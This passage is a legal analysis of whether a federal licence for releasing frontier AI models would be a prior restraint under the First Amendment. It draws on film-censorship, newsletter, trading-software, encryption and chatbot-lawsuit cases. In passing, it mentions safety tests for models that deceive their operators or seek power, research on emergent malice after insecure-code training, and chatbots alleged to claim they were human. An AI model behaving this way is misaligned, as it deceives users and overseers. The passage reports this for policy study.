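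The city refused licences to applicants who were under age, had given false information or had not paid their taxes. Breyer reasoned that a judge could check such grounds quickly, and that a refusal was unlikely to keep any particular book or film from the public because another shop could sell it. Neither reason applies easily to AI, because a finding that a model is dangerous could require weeks of expert evidence, and if the office refuses a model, nobody else can offer it.

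### The argument that a model licence would pass

Mark and Scher class model licences as administrative prior restraints and rely on this line of cases. They read the cases to mean that a licensing scheme is lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government must justify any refusal. They argue that a licensing decision, unlike an order like the one in *Near*, comes at the end of a regular process and does not ban publication outright.

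They add that safety tests look for dangerous conduct, such as a model deceiving its operators or seeking power, rather than opinions. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when a user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests. Preventing a model from giving instructions for a biological weapon seems to them closer to a ban on conduct. If a court accepted this and called the tests content-neutral, the licence would face only intermediate scrutiny. Preventing catastrophic risks would then surely count as an important interest, since courts have found road safety and energy conservation important enough.

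Mark and Scher also set out the opposing argument. Testers mostly examine text, and training a model to pass a test can unintentionally alter its other answers. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models became malicious in unrelated conversations. A mandatory test could therefore change what a model tells people about politics even if the government never mentioned politics. Mark and Scher concede that tests for biological weapons will probably require filtering by content.

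For a content-based licence, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on material support for designated terrorist groups, even as applied to people who wanted to teach the groups peaceful ways to settle disputes. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. They conclude that strict scrutiny can accommodate risks that are some way off, and that published weights resemble material support because they supply what a dangerous group lacks.

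*Holder* helps the government less than they suggest. The law punished people who knowingly worked with named organisations, and Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that it left independent advocacy alone. A developer that publishes weights is not working with any group. The case also concerned a criminal statute rather than a permit, so the Court never considered whether an official could delay speech while deciding if it might help a terrorist.

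Mark and Scher also overstate one point in the government's favour. They write that a content-neutral rule about the time, place and manner of speech needs no procedural safeguards, but *Thomas* exempted such rules only from the *Freedman* safeguards. Mark did most of the work on the paper, under Scher's supervision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which employs Scher, introduces an online version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), with a note that calls the analysis a starting point because the subject lies outside its team's expertise.

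### An invented licence

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to release a frontier model without a licence from a new federal office. The office has 45 days to review an application, which it may extend, and must refuse a licence if the release would pose an "unreasonable risk" to the public. The company may appeal to a federal court only after a refusal. Suppose too that a court treats the release of a model as speech.

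The court would next decide whether the licence is content-based, and precedents support either answer. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a rule that singles out a topic is content-based even if the government has no hostile motive. Refusing a licence because the model explains how to culture a pathogen seems to fit that description. But in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court held that a rule does not become content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. By that reasoning, testers may read a model's output to see whether the model can break into a computer network without making the rule content-based. An "unreasonable risk" standard covers both situations, so the answer might vary from one refusal to the next.

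If the licence is content-based, almost every part of it fails:

- **The deadline.** Forty-five days might be acceptable alone, but the office can extend the review without limit. Dallas lost because of a similar gap.
- **The appeal.** The office need never go to court. The company has to bring the case, and until it wins it cannot release the model. It cannot even sue while the office is still extending its review. With one extension of 45 days and a court as slow as Maryland's, the company would wait about seven months for a first ruling.
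- **The burden of proof.** The law does not require the office to prove anything. In practice the company would have to persuade the office, and then the court, that its model was safe.
- **The standard.** "Unreasonable risk" gives no indication of which risks count, how large they must be, or what the office should compare them with. An official could apply it to a model that gives accurate but unwelcome information about vaccines.

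A government that followed every *Freedman* safeguard would still have to satisfy strict scrutiny, or perhaps Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, before it could refuse to license a model because of what it explains. *Freedman* let a censor stop films that the Constitution did not protect, and obscenity was already unprotected, but there is no such category for dangerous technical knowledge. Incitement and speech that forms part of a crime are unprotected, but an accurate explanation of how a virus spreads is generally neither.

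If the licence is content-neutral, most of it survives. Under *Thomas* the office would not have to sue to defend a refusal, and the company could reasonably be required to wait for a refusal before appealing. Forty-five days is longer than the 28 Chicago had, but testing a frontier model is harder than checking whether a park is available. The open-ended extension would probably still fail, since a court cannot effectively review a decision that the office has not made.

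The hardest part to predict is how a court would treat the phrase "unreasonable risk." The government would cite the nearly identical phrase "unreasonable danger," which Scalia accepted. But a park official deals with familiar hazards, such as a crowd too large for a lawn, while people disagree about whether AI models pose some of the risks at all. A judge would probably want the office to define "unreasonable risk" in a published rule, which *Lakewood* permits as long as the rule binds the office.

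Even then, *Thomas* is an imperfect fit. Chicago needed permits because two large groups cannot use the same lawn at the same time, and the campaigners could apply again for another date or place. Releasing one model does not prevent the release of another, and a refused developer would have nowhere else to release its model, although a licence that blocked only the publication of weights would still let it offer a hosted service.

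### Judging text that does not exist

The most serious objection to this comparison is that a model reviewer has no finished work to judge. A film board watched the film, and if the exhibitor sued, the judge could watch the same film and decide whether it was obscene. A model will produce different text for each user, nearly all of it after the licence decision. Most of that text will plainly be protected, so no one can establish that all of it is unprotected.

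Courts have been suspicious of restraints on works that do not yet exist. The injunction in *Near* covered future issues of a newspaper because of past ones. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that let judges bar a theatre from showing films nobody had yet reviewed because it had shown obscene films before. Refusing to license a model would go further, because it would block many users' future conversations on the basis of a sample that the testers had prompted themselves.

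Supporters of licensing can reasonably answer that the office does not need to predict conversations, because it is testing what the model can do. A fire inspector can approve a bookshop before the owner stocks the shelves, and in *FW/PBS* O'Connor treated that kind of check more leniently because the official does not judge the content of speech. If testers find that a model can take over a company's network without help, that finding holds whatever a user later asks.

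This answer works well for cyber attacks that the model carries out itself, but less well for knowledge about weapons. That capability is the ability to explain something, and the only way to measure it is to read the explanations. The office would then be refusing a licence because of what the model might say, like an inspector refusing a shop because of a book it might stock. The office also could not ask for a cut, as the Maryland board could when it objected to a scene. It could ask the company to filter certain answers, which suggests that a licence with conditions would be easier to defend than a power to refuse outright.

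Companies regularly change a model after release, by training it further or altering its standing instructions. If each change requires a new application, the developer depends on the office's goodwill year-round, much like the *Plain Dealer* with its annual permit. If no change requires one, the model may soon behave differently from the version the office approved. A workable law would require a new application only when a change measurably increases one of the dangerous capabilities.

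### Building the protections in anyway

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech. He recommends that Congress write a law that would survive either answer rather than wait for the courts to settle the question, and argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections.

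Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, a newsletter that summarises Lawfare articles, prints one writer's argument about restricting open-weight models. He sees the export control system as the only realistic tool the government now has for doing so, and one it could use with few checks. He argues that if a developer challenged such a restriction in court and the government lost, it might be unable to regulate the release of weights at all in the near term, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law. If the government won, officials would have a power over models that the public has reason to fear.

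Mark and Scher give similar advice, recommending that policymakers assume a high level of First Amendment protection in order to avoid litigation after regulation has begun. The advice seems sound, because most of the protections are things a careful agency would want in any case. Applied to the invented licence, they would produce something like this:

| Original clause | Redraft | When the change is needed |
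|---|---|---|
| Refusal for "unreasonable risk" | Refusal only for listed capabilities, such as carrying out a cyber attack unaided, measured by published tests and compared with models already available. The office may not consider opinions or the company's past statements. | Under either classification |
| 45 days, with extensions | 45 days, plus one extension of 15 days with written reasons. The company may release the model if the office does nothing by then. | Under either classification |
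| Appeal by the company after refusal | The office must go to court before the deadline and prove its case. The judge may hold the release for a short fixed period and must then decide quickly. | If the licence is content-based |
| Refusal of the whole model | The office must first consider conditions, such as filters, or a hosted service in place of published weights. | If the licence is content-based, and prudent otherwise |

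Under the redraft, a dangerous model could reach the market because the licensing office was slow or understaffed, whereas the original licence would keep it off until the office acted. Some supporters of licensing would say this defeats the purpose. They want the company to bear the burden of proof because nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe or dangerous. The short court-ordered hold reduces the problem but does not remove it, and a judge would have to grant it on incomplete evidence.

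An office that wanted to stop a model would also need to finish its tests and file a case within sixty days. It could manage this if the company had to share test results and give access during training, so that the office already knew the model well when the sixty days began. The government would have to pay for testers who could keep up with the developers and lawyers who could explain the results to a judge.

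## Licences for software that gives advice or instructions

American agencies have required licences, or something close to them, for investment newsletters, programs for trading currency futures, and encryption code. These are the nearest precedents for licensing an AI model that produces text. In each dispute the agency said it was regulating a business or a tool, and the person who wrote the newsletter or program replied that the agency was regulating speech.

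### Advice to a client and advice to the public

Christopher Lowe ran an investment company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 required. He had convictions for misappropriating a client's money, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud, and stealing from a bank. In 1981 the SEC revoked the company's registration and barred him from working with any investment adviser. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular stocks. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC asked a court to stop him permanently. It did not claim that anything he had printed was false, and it had no evidence that he had traded in the stocks he discussed.

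An appeals court agreed with the SEC, reasoning that a disbarred lawyer may not sell legal advice either. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. All eight participating justices voted for Lowe but disagreed on the reasons.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, relied on the statute. The Act exempted the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". Stevens read "bona fide" as describing the publication, so the publisher's criminal record was irrelevant. Congress had passed the Act nine years after *Near* and two years after *Lovell*, and he inferred that Congress meant to license people who give personal advice and to leave the press alone. Lowe's newsletters were exempt as long as his dealings with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal". The Court therefore did not decide whether the Constitution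 would have allowed the SEC to stop him from publishing.

Justice Byron White, joined by two others, thought the Act plainly covered Lowe, so he had to answer the constitutional question. He explained why governments can license lawyers, whose work is mostly talking and writing. Someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and judges what suits that client is practising a profession, and what he says is incidental to the practice, as the words of an offer are incidental to a contract. Someone who does not know his readers' circumstances, and does not claim to judge for any of them, is publishing, and a licensing requirement for publishing must satisfy the First Amendment. White added that Congress could not avoid this requirement by declaring editorial writers to be trustees for their readers and then licensing them.

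The SEC feared that Lowe, given his record, would later print something fraudulent. White thought this far too weak a reason to block everything Lowe wrote, since the government could punish fraud when it happened. He would have let the SEC require publishers like Lowe to file reports, because a reporting rule does not stop anyone from speaking. On that reasoning, a duty on AI developers to disclose test results is much less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a licence requirement.

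### Trading software that left the decision to the user

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. It required people who sold futures advice to more than fifteen customers a year to register as trading advisers. Registrants paid $100 a year, took a few hours of ethics training and opened their records to inspection. But the CFTC could refuse an applicant for "moral turpitude" or "other good cause", and publishing without registration carried up to five years in prison.

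Frank Taucher, Robert Miner and other sellers of books, newsletters and software sued. Miner's program took price data and settings chosen by the user and displayed an analysis that could include buy and sell signals. It did not collect information about the user's savings or appetite for risk, so two people who entered the same data saw the same result. It could not place trades. Another plaintiff, Stephen Briese, had written a program that gave buy and sell signals for currencies, but had stopped selling it for fear of the CFTC.

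In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the CFTC could not make these publishers register. Judge Ricardo Urbina adopted White's distinction and found that the publishers did not "exercise judgment" for anybody. They sold every customer the same product, had no personal contact with customers, and left them to decide what to do. He treated the software and the books alike. Because the rule was a licence to publish, he would have upheld it only to prevent a harm "both great and certain", and he found the chance that somebody might sell bad advice neither great nor certain. In March 2000 the CFTC exempted newsletter publishers, software developers and website operators from registration, according to the Institute for Justice's *First Amendment Lawsuit Ends CFTC's Campaign Against On-Line Publishers and Software Developers* (2000), an announcement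 by the publishers' lawyers.

*Taucher* is only a trial court's decision, but it held that a $100 registration requirement was a prior restraint. A frontier licence, with months of testing and a real prospect of refusal, would burden a developer far more.

### What a licensed professional may say

White's line left the government free to license the professions, and some lower courts later gave professionals' speech less protection than other people's. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services that included abortion. The Court sided with the centres but kept two exceptions for professional speech. The government may require professionals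 to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their own services, and it may regulate professional conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally, for example by requiring surgeons to explain the risks before operating.

*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned the conduct exception. Colorado prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged the ban. The Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy* recounts that she stressed that her counselling consisted only of speech and that she prescribed no medication. The lower courts upheld the ban as a regulation of professional conduct.

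On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Chiles by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law, which let counsellors support a young person's identity but not try to change it, "censors speech based on viewpoint". He sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail, according to the court-news site SCOTUSblog. An automated case summary, Caselaw Logger's *Chiles v. Salazar*, describes the opinion as building on *NIFLA*'s full protection for professional speech.

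Gorsuch called the question in the case "a narrow one" (Mauler and Osorio, *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026). Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined him but thought a more viewpoint-neutral law might be harder to judge (Bloomberg Government, *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling*, 2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the ruling could undermine the states' power to regulate medical care.

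Chiles had a licence and did not dispute that Colorado could require one, so the government can probably still decide who may practise a profession that consists of talking. But it must justify controlling what a licensed person tells a client.

### A chatbot as adviser or publisher

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot her age, income and debts and asks whether she should sell her shares. The answer depends on her circumstances, whereas Lowe's newsletter and Miner's program took no account of any individual's circumstances. Under the distinction White drew, answering her looks like the work of an adviser. If she asks only how interest rates affect share prices, the answer is closer to a newsletter.

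The developer would reply that it has never heard of the woman, whereas White wrote about a speaker who is "directly acquainted" with a client's circumstances and claims to judge on the client's behalf. It can say that it has built a better version of Miner's program, in which the customer enters the data and decides what to do with the result. This reply is weaker if the company advertises the chatbot as a personal financial adviser.

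Even if the government won this argument, it could license only a particular kind of advice, such as investment advice. Professional licences protect clients from incompetent or dishonest advisers, whereas a frontier model licence is mainly meant to protect third parties from what a user or the model might do. It would also cover conversations about history, cooking and politics, which people can have without a licence.

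The argument is even harder to make after *Chiles*, because an office that refused a licence over a model's answers would be controlling what an adviser says as well as who may advise. Much would depend on the reason for refusal. Refusing a model because it explains how to make a nerve agent is probably content-based, but it doesn't favour one side of a debate, so it resembles the more neutral law that Kagan and Sotomayor had in mind. Refusing a model because it questions official advice on vaccines, while approving one that defends that advice, would be very close to what Colorado did.

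The form of release also matters. A developer that publishes weights gives everybody the same file, knows nothing about the people who download it, and cannot change their copies afterwards. Urbina relied on facts like these when he classed Taucher and the others as publishers. A hosted chatbot that remembers a customer's past conversations is much more like an adviser. White's distinction would therefore give the most protection to the kind of release that worries regulators most, if courts treat weights as speech at all.

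### Signals that customers were told to obey

Anthony Vartuli's company, AVCO, sold a program called Recurrence for up to $4,500. Customers connected it to a live feed of market prices, and it signaled when to buy and sell Swiss franc futures. AVCO advertised that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704 but did not disclose that the result was simulated. Customers who traded on the signals lost substantial sums. AVCO took in more than $4 million and never registered with the CFTC.

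In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the findings that AVCO had committed fraud and illegally failed to register. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, so the fraud issue was easier than the registration issue, which raised the question of whether the program's signals were speech.

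Judge Robert Sack accepted much of Vartuli's argument. He agreed that requiring registration before protected speech is a prior restraint, and that words on a screen deserve the same protection as words on paper. He also doubted that AVCO's advice was personal, because the company knew nothing about individual customers. White's distinction would therefore have favoured Vartuli.

Sack ruled against him because of how AVCO had told customers to use the program. AVCO had advertised that there was nothing to interpret, urged customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing", and said in one advertisement that a customer needed a "lack of ego". At trial the defendants had objected to evidence of customers' losses on the ground that those customers had not followed the system. Sack concluded that the signals worked like a command that starts or stops a machine, because they were meant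 to produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". He thought it made no difference that a customer telephoned a broker, when the program could have sent the order electronically. He also concluded that none of the usual reasons for protecting speech, such as the search for truth or personal autonomy, applied.

Sack limited the ruling in two ways. First, he said that some customers had probably used Recurrence only as a source of information, and that for them its output might well have been protected speech. Second, AVCO still had to register for its automatic system, but the trial judge had gone too far by forbidding it to publish the program in any form without registration, so Sack told him to narrow the injunction to "systems for the automatic trading of futures contracts". Sack also noted that doctors, army officers and religious leaders all give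 orders, and that courts must look carefully at each case before denying protection to such language. Only one other judge joined this part of the opinion. The third agreed with the result but thought the court should have avoided the constitutional questions.

Recurrence and Briese's program both displayed the word "sell", and the main difference was what the sellers told their customers to do in response. Under this reasoning, a company might escape registration by adding a sentence that invites customers to think for themselves. A sensible court would look past such a sentence to how people actually use the product.

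### A reader who decides and a machine that acts

When a chatbot explains the case for selling a stock, the user can read the explanation, question it and decide for herself, as Miner's customers did, so *Vartuli* gives the government little support for licensing such a chatbot.

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself using other software, can be given access to the user's brokerage account and sell the stock. Nobody reads the order before the broker's computer acts on it. If Recurrence's signals were not speech when a person had to pass them on, the agent's order has an even weaker claim to protection. In computer security, a chatbot that explains a software flaw to a programmer is providing information, while an agent that sends the commands to exploit the flaw is operating somebody else's computer. A rule about the agent's commands regulates conduct, so the government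 would need much less to justify it than a rule about the chatbot's explanation.

Many products fall between the two. A coding assistant may propose a command and wait for the user to approve it. A user who reads each proposal is exercising judgment, but one who approves hundreds without looking is close to the human "conduit" that Sack described. The same product will have both kinds of user, so a court would probably ask how the company sells it and how most people use it. If the company told customers in an advertisement to leave the agent working overnight, that would help the government, just as AVCO's advertisements helped the CFTC.

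Extending *Vartuli* to weapons would stretch the case too far, though the government might argue that a novice who follows a chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen step by step, without understanding them, is also an automaton. Recurrence's customers had handed over the decision whether to trade, whereas the novice has already decided to make the pathogen and wants to know how. If detailed instructions lost protection whenever a reader followed them closely, cookery books and repair manuals would lose it too, and Sack's warning about orders suggests he did not intend that.

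Some of what an agent does is speech rather than conduct. An agent that emails a senator or posts an essay online is communicating with people, even if its user never checked the text. A licence that relied on *Vartuli* would have to cover only effects such as moving money or altering a computer system, because a rule covering every action by an agent would also restrict speech.

### Code that people read and code that only computers read

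Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle in the early 1990s and wanted to publish it as a scientific paper and as source code, the text that programmers write and read. Federal export rules required a licence for encryption software. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held 2–1 that source code is expression and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* reported at the time. The rules failed because they gave officials boundless discretion and lacked safeguards such as prompt decisions and judicial review, according to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. *Freedman* had required largely the same safeguards of film censors.

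The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion later in 1999, so no court has to follow it. It is still the closest any appeals court has come to ruling on whether the government can require a licence to publish software because the software is dangerous.

Mark and Scher read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, the translated version of a program that a computer runs, because it communicates with a machine and not with people. This reading supports their view that weights are probably unprotected. Weights do resemble object code in that people cannot read them directly, but the holding in *Bernstein* concerned source code, and Mark and Scher regard the status of software as unsettled.

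The distinction between expression and action is less useful for what a model produces, because the same text can fall on either side of it. If a chatbot writes a short program for a programmer who studies and corrects it, the program would be expression under *Bernstein*'s reasoning. An agent may write the same program and run it immediately without anyone reading it, and running it is an act even though the code is just as readable. A licensing law therefore could not simply exempt source code. It would have to distinguish code given to a reader from code sent straight to a computer.

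### A licence for acting

Sack's narrowed injunction suggests how to draft a licence that avoids restricting speech. Congress could require approval before a company offers a frontier model as an agent that operates computers, accounts or machinery without a person making the decisions, but require no licence for the same model's chat service. The company could not avoid the requirement merely because its model also produces speech, since AVCO had to register for its automatic system even though Recurrence may also have been speech for some customers. But if the company offered the agent without approval, a court could bar only the agent, not the chat service.

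This would work best for hosted services, where the company controls which tools the model can use. It would work badly for published weights, because anyone who downloads a model can use ordinary software to connect it to a browser or a bank account. The government would then have to license the people who build agents from the weights, many of whom it could not find, or defend a restriction on publishing the weights.

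Such a licence would cover automated cyber attacks but not a chatbot that teaches someone to make a weapon. To license the chatbot, the government would have to justify a restraint on speech.

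## Garcia v. Character Technologies and whether a model's output is speech

The cases on newspapers, film boards and investment newsletters apply to a chatbot only if its answers, or the act of offering it to the public, count as someone's speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over a boy's death, one of the first judges to face this question left it open.

### The lawsuit

Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a few months, grew withdrawn, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with that character. At the time, app stores rated the app as suitable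 for children 12 and over.

Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company's computing power and, she alleged, the original technology. She claimed the app was a defective product because its design led users to treat the characters as people. The characters imitated stuttering and typing, and many insisted they were real when asked. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbots' output was speech that users had a right to receive.

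On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling settled no facts. Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let others proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

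The judge held that Character Technologies could rely on the First Amendment rights of its users. Litigants normally cannot assert other people's rights, but courts make exceptions for sellers when a law restricts their customers' access to what they sell. She cited, among other examples, a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women.

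The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech. It compared its characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway answered that the question was *how* a chatbot resembles those media, and that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.)

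Conway looked to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about state laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. Barrett thought that a company makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to carry out its own policy. She questioned whether the same is true if the company asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and no person decides what is hateful. Conway thought Character A.I.'s output looked more like the second situation.

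She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". This left the question open, although Courthouse News reported that she had ruled the output was not speech. The law professor Eric Goldman drew attention to the words "at this stage" in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The company could have raised the argument again with better evidence about how its model worked.

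Conway also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, but only for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). This let her examine features such as the characters' human mannerisms under ordinary product law without deciding whether their messages were speech.

The company wanted to appeal immediately instead of waiting for the case to end. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal. It warned that early rulings on a new technology tend to last, citing a 1997 decision on the legal immunity of online services that hundreds of courts went on to follow.

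The Associated Press (2026) reported that in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it. The lawsuit is therefore unlikely to produce a final answer on whether a model's output is speech, and a trial judge's provisional ruling binds no other court.

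The ruling on users' rights may matter more for a licensing law than the refusal to call the output speech. If other judges agree with Conway, a developer could challenge a licence by arguing that it violates customers' right to read the model's output, without having to prove that the developer was expressing anything itself.

### Whose speech it might be

Nobody in the case claimed that a chatbot has rights of its own. Conway observed in a footnote that it is not a person, and FIRE replied that no party had said otherwise. The argument for protection depends on the rights of the people who make and use the model. In a law-review article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that a company may be speaking through its model, that users may be speaking with the model's help, and that users have a right to hear what it produces. They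 gave the most weight to users' rights. The digital-rights group EFF made similar points in a joint brief in Garcia's case.

The developer's claim rests on the choices that shape a model, including what data to train it on, which answers to reward during training, and what it should refuse. Barthold (2026) compares these choices to an editor's in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom. His main precedents are *Moody*, in which a majority of the Court treated choosing and ranking other people's posts as expression, and *Hurley* (1995), in which the Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group. The Court regarded the parade as the organisers' own expression even though they had admitted almost everybody else without editing what they said.

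Barthold adds an example from 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google for the message, and Google changed the system. He takes this as evidence that the public already regards a model's output as its maker's expression.

That argument works well for politics and tone, which companies do try to control. FIRE makes a related reply to Barrett, arguing that a model sorting hateful posts applies what its developers taught it about hatred and so carries out a human choice. But licensing proposals mostly concern capabilities that developers try to suppress. A company that has trained its model to refuse questions about nerve agents can hardly claim that an answer a user coaxed out of it was the company's editorial decision, so its own right to speak is weakest for the outputs that licensing would mostly target.

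Barthold treats too lightly another difference between a chatbot and the parade or the newsfeed. The marchers and the people who posted were human speakers, and the organisers or platforms chose among them, whereas a model writes sentences that nobody had written before. Barthold answers that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land either. He argues that if judges required a certain amount of human choice, they would have to reconsider the status of photographs, and that some human choice anywhere in the chain should be enough if the end product is expressive.

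Barthold lists two more rulings from 2025 that relied on Barrett's opinion, one by the Ninth Circuit in *NetChoice v. Bonta* and one by a North Carolina court in a case against TikTok. He complains that the judges treated her questions as answers. Both cases concerned social media feeds, so they are only indirect evidence of how a court would treat text that a model composes.

A user has a strong claim to be speaking when she adopts a chatbot's text as her own. If she asks a chatbot to draft a petition, edits it and sends it to her senator, the petition is plainly her speech, just as it would be if a friend had helped. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive AI-made videos of election candidates. FIRE cites the ruling as implying that AI output is speech. But the law restricted distributing the videos, and a person who posts one is a speaker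 whatever software made it. The ruling therefore has little bearing on an answer that a chatbot gives to one person who never repeats it.

The listener's right is the best argument for protecting those private answers, and Barthold traces it through several Supreme Court decisions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a federal law let the Post Office withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Court held that even the card was too great a burden on Corliss Lamont's right to receive the *Peking Review*. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Court struck down a Texas rule requiring a licence to recruit union members, partly because it infringed the workers' right to hear the organiser. Requiring a licence for a model would interfere with readers far more than the card in *Lamont* did.

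The listener's right has limits that Barthold partly concedes. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court recognised that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, but let the government keep him out of the country. A court could treat a model that is refused a licence in the same way, as a source the public would like to hear but cannot insist on having. Americans could still read Mandel's books, however, while nobody can read the answers an unreleased model would have given.

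### The case that nobody is speaking

Law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's output is not protected because it has no protected speaker. In his view, the model does not qualify as one, and the developer is not communicating the answer because it built the system to be able to say almost anything, including things its staff have never thought of and would reject. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's expression. The user asks the question but does not speak the answer.

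Garcia's lawyers similarly argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to convey a message. They cited a 1983 appeals court decision about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners objected to buying a business licence for his performances. The judges joked that Blackie could speak for himself, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. A chatbot is a harder case because it produces long, intelligible arguments from text that people wrote and training that people designed.

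Salib's position explains the video-game precedent better than his opponents' does. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent games to children, reasoning that games convey ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do. FIRE argues that a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character does the same, and that readers have long been able to steer choose-your-own-adventure stories. But somebody wrote every page of those stories, and the designers of the games in *Brown* had written or approved the dialogue. FIRE also quotes a 2025 ruling that protected a game company because its algorithms "generated words and images its human creators intended", but Salib thinks a chatbot's answer lacks that intention.

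*Lamont* is less helpful to Salib. Its holding concerned the rights of the addressee, who could not rely on the First Amendment rights of Chinese publishers abroad because they had none. Mark and Scher cite Volokh's point that the Court protects speech by foreign propagandists and by the dead because the audience benefits. A defender of Salib's view can reply that the propagandist and the dead author at least meant something. Mark and Scher agree, and they compare a chatbot's reader to somebody who hears a tree fall, since hearing the crash does not make it speech.

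The Court has never had to separate the value of information from the intention behind it, because until recently nearly all text had an author. It came close to protecting information as such in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which both Barthold and FIRE cite. There it treated doctors' prescribing records as speech and described facts as the starting point for much important speech. A judge persuaded by that reasoning would probably protect an accurate explanation of a disease whether a doctor or a model wrote it.

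FIRE's other objections concern the consequences of holding that a model's output is not speech. People have sued AI companies for defamation over what chatbots said about them, and FIRE points out that only speech can defame. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court applied defamation law to a chatbot's output and ruled for the company. But a judge can apply defamation law without deciding whether the output has constitutional protection. If defamation law did not apply, the injured person might still be able to sue over a defective product.

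FIRE also asks whether the government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials, or make them omit the Tuskegee Airmen from military history. This is a serious objection to any view that places AI output entirely outside the First Amendment. Salib would still give output some protection, at the lesser level that courts give to tools and activities that help people speak and listen, such as loudspeakers. A ban on criticising the president would probably still fail under that approach, because it would burden readers for a reason the government may not act on. A neutral safety rule would be much more likely to survive.

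Salib's approach is weakest for mixed cases, such as when a user writes half a speech and lets the model finish it, or copies a model's answer into an essay and changes a few words. Under his account, the same words are not speech at first and become speech a little later. Courts could tolerate this when judging a particular text after the event. A licensing office would have to judge all of a model's uses at once, and many of them would plainly be people's own speech.

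### Algorithms, weights and text

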